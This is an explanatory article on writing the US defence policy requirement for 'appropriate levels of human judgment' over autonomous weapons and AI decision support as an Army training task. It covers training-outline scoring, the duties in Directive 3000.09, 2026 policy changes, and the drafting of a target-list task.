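# Writing "appropriate human judgment" as a military training task with conditions and standards

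## The policy phrase and the format of a military training task

United States defence policy requires people to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. A commander who wants a unit to exercise that judgment well has to train the unit to do it, and military training is organized around tasks. A training task names an action, describes the conditions under which soldiers must perform it, and sets a standard that an observer can see them meet or miss. Writing the policy phrase as a training task means combining two kinds of text that were written for different purposes.

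### The phrase

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), issued in November 2012, required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.) The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reissued that January, kept the sentence almost unchanged, replacing "shall" with "will". Neither version defines "appropriate" where it states the requirement.

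Read literally, the sentence is about engineering, since it requires the system to allow judgment. The directive uses training to address whether the people using the system have that judgment. In 2012 the Department of Defense told the military services to certify that operators had received training in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures "in order to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 text lists training among the things the services must develop so that their weapons allow that judgment, and it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness responsible for policy on training individuals, units and staffs. It also repeats the ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, which likewise call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" while remaining responsible for the AI they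 develop, deploy and use.

So the department expects people to train in appropriate judgment, and it leaves the content of the training to somebody else. In the Army, that somebody has to work in a fixed format. (Other services and allied armies have formats of their own.)

### Task, conditions and standards

The main manual on the subject, the U.S. Army's field manual *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), defines a standard as "the proficiency required to accomplish a task under a specified set of conditions". A narrower document, Training Circular 7-0.4, *Training and Evaluation Outlines*, followed in August 2025. The Army's accompanying announcement, *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025), describes the task as the specific action, the conditions as the circumstances under which a unit carries it out, and the standards as the benchmarks for doing it successfully.

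The manual's definition ties the standard to the conditions. Hitting a target of a known size, at a known distance, at night, with a known number of rounds is much closer to a standard than "hit the target" alone, because another unit can attempt the same thing on another day and a different evaluator can score it. Under the U.S. Army's manual, leaders should keep training their most important tasks after a unit has met the standard, by making the conditions more complex and stressful.

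A training task is either individual or collective. An individual task is a measurable activity that one person accomplishes, such as "Move Under Direct Fire". Officers and sergeants at a headquarters have individual tasks too; the manual's example is "Perform Duties as a Member of a Battalion Staff". A collective task is one that a unit or staff performs together, such as a rifle company's attack. Some collective tasks are mission-essential, meaning the unit trains on them to be proficient in the job the Army designed it for or in a mission it has received. Army headquarters gives most deployable units of company size and above a standard list of these tasks. No unit can stay fully proficient in all of them at once, so commanders choose which to train to the highest level and give the others lower priority.

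Tasks at each level support those at the level above. In the manual's worked example, a company commander picks the mission-essential task of moving to contact with the enemy. A platoon leader then picks platoon tasks that support it, including an attack. A squad leader picks "Conduct Support by Fire", which helps the platoon attack, and below that are individual tasks, such as adjusting artillery fire. The Army calls this linking a task crosswalk. The Army National Guard's *Company Training Management* (2024), a pamphlet for company commanders, counts 71 basic soldier tasks and 55 drills in the outlines under the platoon version of support by fire alone, plus 343 infantry tasks for individuals to choose from. A new task, on judgment or anything else, would need training time that these tasks already compete for.

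### The outline, part by part

The training and evaluation outline is a single document containing everything an evaluator needs for one task. The Army school or staff in charge of the subject, called the proponent, writes it. Trainers use the outline to prepare and practise, evaluators score performance on it, and commanders use the completed copy as feedback on the unit's proficiency.

The page for a training task starts with a number and a title. In 07-CO-1092, "Conduct an Attack – Rifle Company (IBCT)", the digits 07 mark an infantry task, CO means company, and 1092 is the infantry school's number for the task. The letters in brackets stand for infantry brigade combat team and distinguish this task from the attack tasks for companies mounted in Stryker vehicles or heavier armour. The page then gives a conditions statement, a standards statement and a line on whether the unit must perform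 the task with live ammunition. According to the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024), the conditions and standards on the page usually describe what a unit needs for the highest rating.

The body of the outline lists performance steps, the actions that make up the task, with performance measures as sub-steps beneath them. The evaluator marks an item GO if the unit did it to standard, NO-GO if it did not, and N/A if the evaluator did not see it. According to the Army National Guard, evaluators always score the numbered steps, but they score a sub-step only if it is marked with a plus sign or an asterisk. A plus sign marks a critical sub-step, and a unit must get a GO on all of these to earn the top rating. An asterisk marks a leader sub-step, which an officer or sergeant must do personally, and the top rating requires a GO on at least 80 per cent of these.

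Occupying an assembly area, where a unit gathers and prepares for its next move, is a very ordinary company task. The example outline below is invented and much shorter than a real one, but it has the same layout.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Occupy an Assembly Area – Rifle Company |
| Conditions | The company is on the move and receives a battalion order to occupy an assembly area at a given location by a given time. Enemy patrols are active nearby. The radios work. It is dark. |
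| Standards | The company is in position by the time in the order, with sentries covering every direction before other work begins, and reports to battalion that it is ready. |

The steps follow, with the results of two imaginary runs.

| Item | Action | Type | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company prepares to move | Step | GO | GO |
| 1a | The commander gives an order naming the route, the location and the time | Leader | GO | GO |
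| 2 | An advance party clears the area | Step | GO | GO |
| 2a | The party searches the whole area for enemy and mines before the company enters | Critical | GO | GO |
| 2b | The party's leader reports the result to the commander | Leader | GO | GO |
| 3 | The company moves into position | Step | GO | GO |
| 3a | Guides meet each platoon and lead it in | Unmarked | – | – |
| 4 | The company sets up an all-round defence | Step | GO | GO |
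| 4a | Sentries cover every sector before any other work begins | Critical | GO | NO-GO |
| 4b | Platoon leaders agree with their neighbours where the sectors meet | Leader | NO-GO | GO |
| 5 | The company gets ready for its next mission | Step | GO | GO |
| 5a | The commander reports to battalion by the time in the order | Leader | GO | GO |
| 5b | The commander inspects the positions | Leader | GO | GO |

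Each run has twelve scored items and one NO-GO, so each scores 92 per cent. In run A, the platoon leaders skipped a conversation. That leaves them with four of five leader items, exactly 80 per cent, so the top rating is still possible. In run B, soldiers began cleaning weapons before anybody was on watch. That item is critical, so failing it rules out the top rating whatever the total. The drafter's choice of which items to mark as critical with a plus sign therefore determines much of what the task means.

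Scoring even the plainest task takes some judgment. The U.S. Army's fact sheet explains that an outline states what the unit must do but not how, and that in many cases leaders have to rely on doctrine, the unit's own procedures and their experience to decide whether the unit completed a step successfully. For example, item 2a in the table requires a search of the whole area, but the person scoring the task has to decide how thorough a search in the dark must be to earn a GO.

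### The matrix

Rating units only by their number of GOs would reward them for picking easy conditions. To prevent that, each collective outline includes an Objective Task Evaluation Criteria Matrix, a table that rates units on both the measures they passed and the difficulty of the conditions. The manual has three ratings. A unit is Trained (T) if it performs the task without significant shortcomings, Practiced (P) if it has the basics but has shortcomings that may take significant training to fix, and Untrained (U) if it cannot perform the task.

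As the Army National Guard explains them, the columns begin with the operational environment, which covers the kind of enemy and surroundings the exercise reproduces. The training environment is next, and it can be live, virtual (soldiers in simulators) or constructive (forces simulated by computer). Two columns record the leaders and soldiers present, each as a share of the number the unit should have. Another records whether the unit has had an external evaluation in the past twelve months, and the measures passed come after that.

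The thresholds in the table below come from the *Scout Platoon Recon Handover Guide*, an unofficial copy of an Army outline for a reconnaissance task. The guide uses five ratings (T, T-, P, P- and U), while the 2021 manual uses three.

| Column | Bands, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Leaders present, of those required | 85% or more; 75–84%; 65–74%; 60–64%; 59% or less |
| Soldiers present, of those required | 80% or more; 75–79%; 60–74%; 59% or less |
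| External evaluation | Yes; no |
| All performance measures, share GO | 91% or more; 80–90%; 65–79%; 51–64%; 50% or less |
| Critical performance measures | All; fewer than all |
| Leader performance measures, share GO | 90% or more; 80–89%; 79% or less |

The bands presumably follow the order of the ratings, with the top band matching the top rating, though in a row with only two or three bands, one band has to cover several ratings. By these figures, run A above would get a lower rating, because its 92 per cent overall is in the top band but its 80 per cent on the leader items is in the second. The Guard's 80 per cent threshold for a T seems to be from the same scale, after the Army had merged T and T- back into one rating.

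The scout outline also requires a live training environment for a T or a T-, so a platoon could get a GO on every line in a simulator and earn neither. Low attendance can also rule out these ratings, since a good performance with half the leaders missing shows little about the platoon. A T therefore means that the unit performed the task under stated difficulties, which is a stronger claim than that it completed the steps.

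The form is also demanding, and units have not always used it. *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)* (Foo, 2019), an Army Research Institute study, surveyed 106 officers and sergeants in 2015 and 2016. Only 39.8 per cent of those who answered the question said they used outlines 60 per cent of the time or more. Some did not know what T, P and U meant, and others knew the outlines but found them unhelpful. The data are self-reported and old. Foo expected usage to rise because the Army was beginning to require units to base their reports of proficiency in mission-essential tasks on the outlines.

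### Evaluation and assessment

The matrix ends in two boxes, one for the evaluator and one for the commander. The evaluator observes performance and measures it against the standard, which the Army calls evaluation. Only the commander may make the assessment, which is the conclusion about whether the unit is proficient.

The evaluator can come from inside or outside the unit. In a formal external evaluation, the commander two levels up directs the event, and leaders from outside the unit's chain of command observe. They mark each GO or NO-GO and propose a T, P or U, which the U.S. Army's fact sheet describes as the evaluator's opinion of how well the unit did within the conditions and standards. An outline records only one performance, or a few, on particular days. The commander also has reports from subordinate leaders, observations from senior commanders, and what he or she has seen in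 other exercises. Under the manual, the commander should consider all of this but give the completed outlines the most weight.

The U.S. Army's manual gives the example of a fictional captain who had rated her company P at occupying an assembly area and used a field exercise to try to raise the rating. At the next training meeting, she reviewed her platoon leaders' comments, the outlines filled in by evaluators from a neighbouring company, and her own observations, then raised the rating to T. Under the Army National Guard's rules, a commander can go one step above the evaluators' rating after talking to the next higher commander, but can go below it without that discussion. This difference is sensible because a commander has more reason to overrate the unit than to underrate it.

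This split is useful for a task about judgment because the evaluator has to rely on things anyone in the room could have seen, while the commander can draw on knowledge that a form can't capture, such as whether a particular operations officer asks hard questions when nobody is scoring.

### Where judgment strains the format

Someone still has to write down the evaluator's half. A standard must describe something observable, and it must be repeatable, so that two evaluators watching two units under the same conditions would apply it the same way. For example, "post sentries before cleaning weapons" is both observable and repeatable.

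Judgment only partly fits the format of a military training task. Suppose two operators decline a target proposed by a weapon system. One may have noticed that the vehicle on the screen does not match the description in the order, while the other may have been looking at the wrong screen. An evaluator who sees only the refusals would give both a GO. What counts as appropriate also depends on the situation. Thirty seconds of checking may be too long when a missile is incoming and far too short when the operator has all afternoon. A standard of "thirty seconds" is therefore repeatable but sometimes wrong. Changing it to "an appropriate time" would make it always right, but evaluators could disagree about whether an operator had met it.

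The Army's own researchers found a similar problem in training that didn't involve AI. Foo argues that breaking a task into steps works extremely well for individual skills such as assembling a weapon, but less well for collective tasks, where success depends heavily on how people think and work together. The Joint Readiness Training Center, one of the Army's large training centres, once kept a database of outline scores. More than 70 per cent of company tasks were rated U, so the ratings barely distinguished one unit from another. Observers there often filled in the checklists long after the session had ended, and units did not always perform the steps in the listed order. These results date from the 1990s and reflect overworked observers as much as the format, but they suggest that a long list of GO and NO-GO items can miss the difference between a good headquarters and a poor one.

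Foo's answer was to describe behaviour in more detail. The follow-on project was to develop five-point scales for the steps of collective tasks, with descriptions of observable conduct attached to the points. This fits the task format because it still scores only what people do. It also assumes that good thinking can be observed in the questions a staff asks, the checks it makes and the orders it changes. That assumption is reasonable for much military work. An attack, for example, requires judgment throughout, and the Army still has a standard for it.

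Judgment is only part of an attack task, but it is the whole of a task built on the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". An evaluator can watch an attack, and if it goes well, that is some evidence that the commander judged well. When the task is judgment itself, the evaluator has no separate result, such as a successful attack, to observe, only a decision and whatever led up to it. It is unclear how much of the phrase's meaning remains once a drafter has kept the parts an evaluator can see and fixed the conditions so that the next unit faces the same case.

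## Which duties in the policy a trainee can perform

Much of the policy on human judgment binds people who will never take part in a unit's exercise, such as engineers, programme managers and senior Pentagon officials. The drafter of a training task therefore has to work out, clause by clause, who must act. The duties left for commanders and operators are narrower and more specific than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" suggests.

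### Who has to act under the directive

Paragraph 1.2.a of the 2023 directive, which contains its best-known phrase, only requires designers to build a weapon that allows judgment. If engineers give a launcher a clear display and a working abort switch, the launcher complies with 1.2.a even when the operator approves every target without looking at the display. Any rule the operator breaks by doing this is outside 1.2.a.

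The duty a trainee can perform is in paragraph 1.2.b, which covers "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons. The Department of Defense requires them to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and against what a force may fire. The paragraph does not use the word "judgment", and the requirement for judgment applies to the people using the weapon mainly through the services' duty to certify operators' training.

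The table below sorts the clauses that matter most to a unit. The last column lists suggested behaviours an evaluator could watch for and is not the department's wording.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Candidate behaviour for a trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a | Designers | Build the weapon so that it allows human judgment | None |
| 1.2.a(3) | Designers | Give operators an understandable display, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off | None |
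| 1.2.c, 4.1 | Senior officials | Approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | None |
| 2.4 | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Set policy for training individuals, units and staffs | None |
| 2.9.b(7) | Military services | Certify that operators have had training | None |
| 1.2.b | People who authorize use | Act with appropriate care, within the law and the rules of engagement | The commander states the permitted targets, the area and the time limit before anyone activates the weapon |
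| 1.2.b | People who direct use | The same | The officer directing the attack confirms that the target still fits the commander's order, and stops the attack if it does not |
| 1.2.b | Operators | The same | The operator checks a proposed target against a second source and reports any mismatch |
| 2.9.b(8) | Services, for operators and commanders | Provide training so that both understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do | Before the mission, the operator tells the commander which of the day's conditions the system handles badly |
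| 2.12.c | Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field | Get approval before using a weapon outside the uses exempt from senior review | The staff compares the mission with the approved uses and refers any doubt upward |
| 1.2.f(1) | All defence personnel who use AI | Exercise judgment and care while remaining responsible | A named officer accepts, changes or rejects the AI output and gives a reason |

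Some design duties also depend on the user's actions. Under paragraph 1.2.a(1), a weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Engineers can build such a weapon, but it will only work as intended if the commander has set the limits and the operator responds when the system needs input. Both acts are easy to observe. For example, an evaluator can check whether an order contains a boundary and an end time.

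The certificate in 2.9.b(7) covers operators but not commanders, although authorizing a weapon's use will often be the commander's job. It also records only that training took place, not that the operator can do the work. Under 2.9.b(8), the services must provide and periodically review training so that both operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it.

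The strongest requirement is in paragraph 4.1.d, which applies to autonomous weapons that need senior review. Before such a weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that its training, along with its controls and doctrine, has "been demonstrated to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Demonstrating this about training seems to require watching trained people perform. Completed training and evaluation outlines would be sensible evidence for those officials, although the directive does not mention them.

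The directive's glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term includes unacceptable collateral damage. An operator could avoid all unintended engagements by refusing every target, but the Department of Defense says that reducing the risk of failure means bringing it to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives, and that it "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A task built on the directive must therefore allow a NO-GO for rejecting a sound target as well as for accepting a bad one.

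### AI that is not a weapon

None of these weapon rules apply when a brigade staff uses a language model to compare plans, because the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The Department of Defense counts identifying, prioritizing and cueing targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive covers software on a missile launcher that ranks targets for the crew. But a headquarters planning tool that ranks the same targets for the crew's commander is probably not a weapon system, in which case the directive does not cover it. The policy's central term is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a critical gap in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

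For AI decision support, the closest text is the first of the five AI ethical principles from 2020, which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It omits the words "human" and "over the use of force" found in the more famous phrase in paragraph 1.2.a, and its wording is not limited to weapons. It is a better starting point for a training task because it puts the duty to exercise judgment directly on people, while paragraph 1.2.a only requires designers to leave room for that judgment.

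Two of the other principles help supply the content. One calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the other calls for AI that people can disengage or deactivate when it behaves in unintended ways. A staff officer can demonstrate the first by explaining what the planning tool does badly, and the second by setting the tool aside and finishing the plan by hand.

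The principles have far fewer enforcement procedures than the weapon rules. The directive's certificate and pre-fielding check apply to weapons, and nothing in the directive requires a service to certify a staff officer before he or she plans an operation with a language model.

It is also uncertain whether the principles are still in force. They still apply to AI in weapons under the 2023 directive, as long as that text stands. But *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets national security policy on AI without mentioning them. It rescinds the previous administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and "associated guidance". The principles are older than that memorandum, so they are unlikely to count as associated guidance. However, NSPM-11 also orders the department to bring all its relevant policies into line, and the department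 could have withdrawn or replaced the principles in a memo of its own. NSPM-11 probably did not repeal the principles itself, but a drafter should confirm their status before citing them as authority.

The same memorandum is another basis for training staff. It gives the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop and implement an AI curriculum. The curriculum must teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in accordance with the applicable guidance and to stay familiar with the systems' capabilities and limitations. This requirement covers AI in general, including planning tools. But it is a duty to teach, and a person can complete a curriculum without ever catching a bad recommendation.

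The department has already turned at least one duty about non-weapon AI into actions that someone can check. *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, from the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Programmers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Reviewers must check AI-generated code for security weaknesses, logical errors, subtle bugs and several other named problems before it is added to a project.

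A planning task could borrow much of this instruction. A staff could treat a model's estimate of enemy strength as unverified, require a named officer to approve anything that affects where the unit fires, and record which output went into the plan. The comparison is limited because a programmer can run code in a test environment before relying on it, and a brigade cannot do that with an attack. But the instruction shows that the department can regulate the use of AI without settling what "appropriate" means. It also leaves some judgment to the reviewer, who can easily record having looked for subtle bugs even though looking well is hard.

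### Whether a flexible phrase can be a standard

In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment depends on the weapon system, the domain of warfare (land, sea or air, for example) and the context. The term is deliberately flexible because a level that suits one case may be wrong in another.

Some observers regard that flexibility as a weakness. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In Small Wars Journal (2026), the commentator Lushenko called ideas such as appropriate human judgment open to interpretation. Another commentator, Tsotniashvili, said "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems" when discussing the June memorandum's promise of "rigorous oversight", which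 does not name an overseer.

For training, the objection is more technical. An outline that repeats the phrase "appropriate human judgment" gives the evaluator nothing to score, but replacing the phrase with a fixed rule misstates the policy. The earlier choice between "thirty seconds" and "an appropriate time" was an example of this problem.

Military standards already vary with their conditions. A night attack and a daytime attack, for example, can have different time limits, and both limits are still precise. If "appropriate" depends on the system, the domain and the context, a drafter can specify all three in the conditions statement and then write down what is appropriate in that case. The directive uses a similar method to set which weapons need senior review. It exempts autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided that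 an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets. That rule concerns approval rather than judgment, but it also makes a requirement depend on stated circumstances.

Two invented cases show that appropriate judgment can be defined specifically enough to score. In the first, an air-defence crew protects a base against missiles that will arrive in twenty seconds, and no friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area. The commander can appropriately authorize the system in advance for a set area and period while an operator watches and can stop it. An operator who insisted on examining each missile separately would lose the base. In the second, a brigade staff has six hours to review forty targets that an AI tool has nominated near a town. Approving the whole area in advance would be reckless in this case, and a person should check each target before it goes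 to the commander. Most officers would probably accept both answers.

If the same staff has twenty minutes for the same forty targets, it has thirty seconds per target. It could check all forty quickly, check ten properly and hold back the rest, or ask the commander for more time. The conditions are as fixed as before, but experienced officers could easily disagree about the right choice. Adding detail would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes not from missing facts but from how much risk to the mission each officer would accept to reduce the risk to civilians.

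The objection therefore rules out a single standard for every use of AI, but not a standard tied to particular conditions, at least where competent officers would agree on the answer. Where they would disagree, the conditions cannot settle what is appropriate, and the Army school that writes the outline has to choose. That choice is a policy decision. It would reduce the ambiguity that worries the critics, because units can fail a standard such as "check every target." But it also takes a decision away from the trainee, since deciding how much checking a situation needs is part of exercising judgment.

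Lushenko pointed to the argument that designers can build checks into an autonomous weapon, which raises another difficulty with leaving everything to the conditions. If they do, people exercise some of the judgment months before the operator arrives, when they decide what the weapon may attack and when it must stop. That fits paragraph 1.2.a well, but it leaves the operator with less to do. A drafter who ignored this could invent an extra check just to give the trainee something to perform, and the unit would then practise a step it should skip in combat.

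### Changes to the policy in 2026

The sorting above uses the directive's 2023 text, which may be replaced. NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The update is meant to make the department adopt AI deliberately and to keep AI systems within the chain of command. Small Wars Journal reported that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June, asking how the new version would protect Americans and their service members from autonomous weapons and arguing that it would increase the risk to civilians. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. Until a new version is available, a drafter has to work from the 2023 wording and expect to check it again.

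The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". Its policy is that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. These are requirements for the technology, as in paragraph 1.2.a. But an evaluator can watch a person monitor a system and correct it, so a new directive based on this policy would still include tasks to train even if it dropped "human judgment".

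Congress may go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill for the 2027 fiscal year that would put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This change matters because a weapon can allow people to exercise judgment without anyone doing so. The bill would also prohibit applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

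The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the bill as "specifying standards for human judgment", but as the Arms Control Association lists them, these are mostly features of the system rather than training standards. The system must let operators supervise it, include ways to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, supply adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection. These requirements would still help someone drafting a training task more than the phrase "appropriate human judgment" alone. Each of the first three implies an act, such as stopping an attack or taking manual control, that a trainee can perform and an evaluator can time. The evaluator could use the records to compare the information the system had with what the operator did in response.

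The bill's supporting provisions might be just as useful. The department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give trainers realistic cases. It would also have to assess how using AI affects essential warfighting skills, and name a senior official to oversee the work. The skills assessment matters for any task that requires a staff to reject AI output and carry on without it, because a staff that has forgotten how to plan by hand cannot do that.

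None of this is law. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's bill and had not returned to it by 17 November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. Both bills lapse if Congress does not enact a compromise before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

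At the UN talks, the United States has moved away from one of the easiest versions of the principle to train. Draft international rules had required a human to verify a military target selected by AI before a strike. The American and Russian delegations had that requirement removed, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The Army can still require verification in its own training, but it can't present it as an international duty that Washington has accepted.

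A revision to targeting doctrine, the military's official procedure for deciding what to attack, would change the trainee's job the most. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg described the contents in a report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes a move from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI results without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or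 strike targets.

The chapter is about the future and does not authorize anyone to change procedures now, but the two arrangements need different training tasks. When a human has to start each action, the evaluator sees a decision every time. When the AI starts the action and a human monitors it, a good monitor will often do nothing, so an operator who has checked the target and agrees with the system looks the same as one who has stopped paying attention. An evaluator can tell them apart only if the exercise includes something the operator ought to stop, or if the operator has to report what they checked. The conditions statement therefore has to specify who starts the action, because doing nothing could earn a GO under one arrangement and a NO-GO under the other.

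## Where the task belongs: new task, added steps or changed conditions

After identifying acts an evaluator can watch, such as checking a proposed target against a second source, a drafter has to decide where to put them. The Army could publish a stand-alone task with a title like "Employ AI Decision Support – Brigade Staff". (AI decision support is software that gives people estimates, recommendations or target nominations but does not itself apply force.) The Army could instead add performance measures to tasks that staffs already train, such as planning an operation, choosing targets or clearing fires (confirming before anyone shoots that a strike will not hit friendly troops or break a restriction). Or it could leave those tasks' steps unchanged and add an AI tool to the conditions, so that the staff has to meet the existing standard while using the tool.

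As a stand-alone task, "Employ AI Decision Support" breaks several of the Army's rules about what counts as a task, though it would give the subject its own name and page.

### What counts as a task

The Army's communications school uses boards to decide which tasks its soldiers must learn. *Preparation for and Conduct of Critical Task and Site Selection Boards* (U.S. Army Signal Center and Fort Gordon, 2003), the regulation for those boards, has six tests for whether a statement is a task. The last column below shows how the stand-alone title does on each test.

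| Test | The regulation's example | "Employ AI Decision Support" |
|---|---|---|
| Definite start and end | A brake repair starts when the brakes fail and ends when they work | Unclear, since a staff may have the tool open all day |
| Observable performance | The repaired car stops when someone tests it | Partly, since an evaluator can see people using the tool |
| Measurable output | The repaired field telephone rings | The title names no output |
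| Done for its own sake | Repairing the telephone passes, but troubleshooting it fails | Staffs use the tool to produce something else, such as a plan |
| Highly specific | "Ferry the Aircraft to Augusta, Montana" passes, but "Operate the Airplane" fails | "Employ" is as loose as "operate" |
| Fairly short, usually under a day | A repair, unless the parts are late | Depends on what the staff is using it for |

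The Signal Center objects to "Operate the Airplane" as a task title because a pilot could satisfy it by taxiing up and down the ramp. Likewise, a staff could employ an AI tool by typing in a question and ignoring the answer. A more specific title would solve that problem but leave the question of purpose. An intelligence officer checks an AI tool's estimate of enemy strength because the staff needs a plan, just as a technician troubleshoots a telephone because somebody needs to make a call. Judged by its purpose, checking AI output is a step in another task.

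The regulation is more than twenty years old and covers individual tasks, so it does not settle the matter for a brigade staff, but other Army texts apply similar tests. An older regulation, *CON Reg 350-100-1*, also required a task to have identifiable starting and ending points and a measurable product. The *Directorate of Training and Doctrine Public Webpage* of the Medical Center of Excellence, the Army's medical school, defines an individual task as the lowest level of behaviour in a job that is performed for its own sake, and a collective task as "discrete, observable and measurable".

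The Army does not always follow these tests. Its main training manual gives "Perform Duties as a Member of a Battalion Staff" as an example of an individual task, though that task has no obvious end and names no product. So the tests are a good reason to avoid a task called "Employ AI Decision Support", but the Army could still publish one.

### Rewriting "exercise appropriate judgment"

*Systems Approach to Training Analysis* (2004), a pamphlet from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), requires the title of a collective task to have one action verb, an object, and a qualifier giving the type and level of unit. The verb must be observable, measurable and reliable. One of the pamphlet's examples is "Breach Obstacle" for a mechanized infantry company.

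That excludes many of the verbs people use to describe judgment. IACET's *A Primer on Learning Outcomes*, a guide from a civilian training body, explains that instructors may want learners to "understand" or "appreciate" something but cannot see them doing it. Instructors cannot see learners "consider" something either.

The drafts below are attempts to turn the policy phrase into a title that follows the rules. They use the earlier case of the brigade staff with forty AI-nominated targets and six hours to review them.

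| Draft title | Problem |
|---|---|
| Exercise Appropriate Human Judgment | It has no start, no end and no visible action |
| Understand AI Target Nominations | An evaluator cannot see understanding |
| Consider AI Target Nominations | An officer who reads the screen in silence may or may not be considering it |
| Analyze AI Target Nominations | Army glossaries accept "analyze" as a measurable verb, but the title does not say what the analysis should produce |
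| Override Faulty AI Target Nominations | An evaluator can see an override, but the title tells the staff what to do and ignores the sound nominations |
| Check AI Target Nominations | An evaluator can see some checks, but the staff checks targets only because the commander needs a list |
| Prepare a Target List | None, once the conditions and standard supply the details |

The final title no longer mentions AI or judgment. AI appears instead in the conditions, under which the staff has forty nominations from an AI tool, other reports to compare them with, and six hours. The standard could then read: "Within six hours, the staff gives the commander a list that recommends every nominated target meeting the commander's criteria and no others, after comparing each nomination with a report that did not come from the tool." A complete outline would need much more, but an evaluator could already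 score this. The task starts when the nominations arrive and ends when the commander receives the list.

Most of the policy phrase remains in some form. "Human" becomes the staff, who must make the comparison themselves, and "judgment" becomes the comparison and the resulting recommendations. "Appropriate" becomes the commander's criteria, the time limit and the requirement for a separate report. "Appropriate" loses the most meaning, because the drafter now decides how much checking is enough.

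Keeping "appropriate" in the standard would not restore that decision. TRADOC warned that words like "correctly" and "properly" are not clear enough for a performance measure, because every reader should understand the same requirement. "Appropriately" is no clearer. The drafter also cannot avoid the problem by making the standard refer to the measures below it. The Signal Center's regulation says that a writer whose standard is only "in accordance with the performance measures" was probably looking for an easy way out and "probably did not have a task either".

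The target-list standard covers both a result and a method. TRADOC called a standard for a result a product standard and recommended it when the method does not matter, as with a camouflaged position that nobody can see from 35 metres in front. But a target list can be right by luck, for instance if the tool made no mistakes that day and the staff approved everything. A process standard covers only the method, so a staff could meet it by making all forty comparisons and still draw the wrong conclusion from ten of them. For judgment about AI output, the drafter needs both kinds in one standard, which the Army's rules allow.

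The performance measures under the standard must be just as concrete. TRADOC distinguished a step, such as a radio operator establishing communications, from the corresponding measure, which lists the people the operator must be able to reach. A step for the target list might be "The intelligence officer checks the nominations". The measure would be "The intelligence officer compared each nomination with a report from another source before the staff recommended it". Measures may cover only the actions of the people performing the task, so the tool's accuracy or speed should not determine whether the staff gets a GO or a NO-GO.

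### How existing tasks handle judgment

The Army has long written tasks that involve judgment, and the examples in TRADOC's pamphlet show several ways to do it. The most common is to make the decision in advance and put the answer in the conditions. In a sample task on treating a burn, the casualty has no other serious wound that still needs treatment, so the soldier does not have to decide which injury to treat first, as a real medic might. In a sample task on building a Bailey bridge, a portable military bridge, somebody has already inspected the area and chosen the site, so the unit has to show only that it can build the bridge, not that it knows where to put it.

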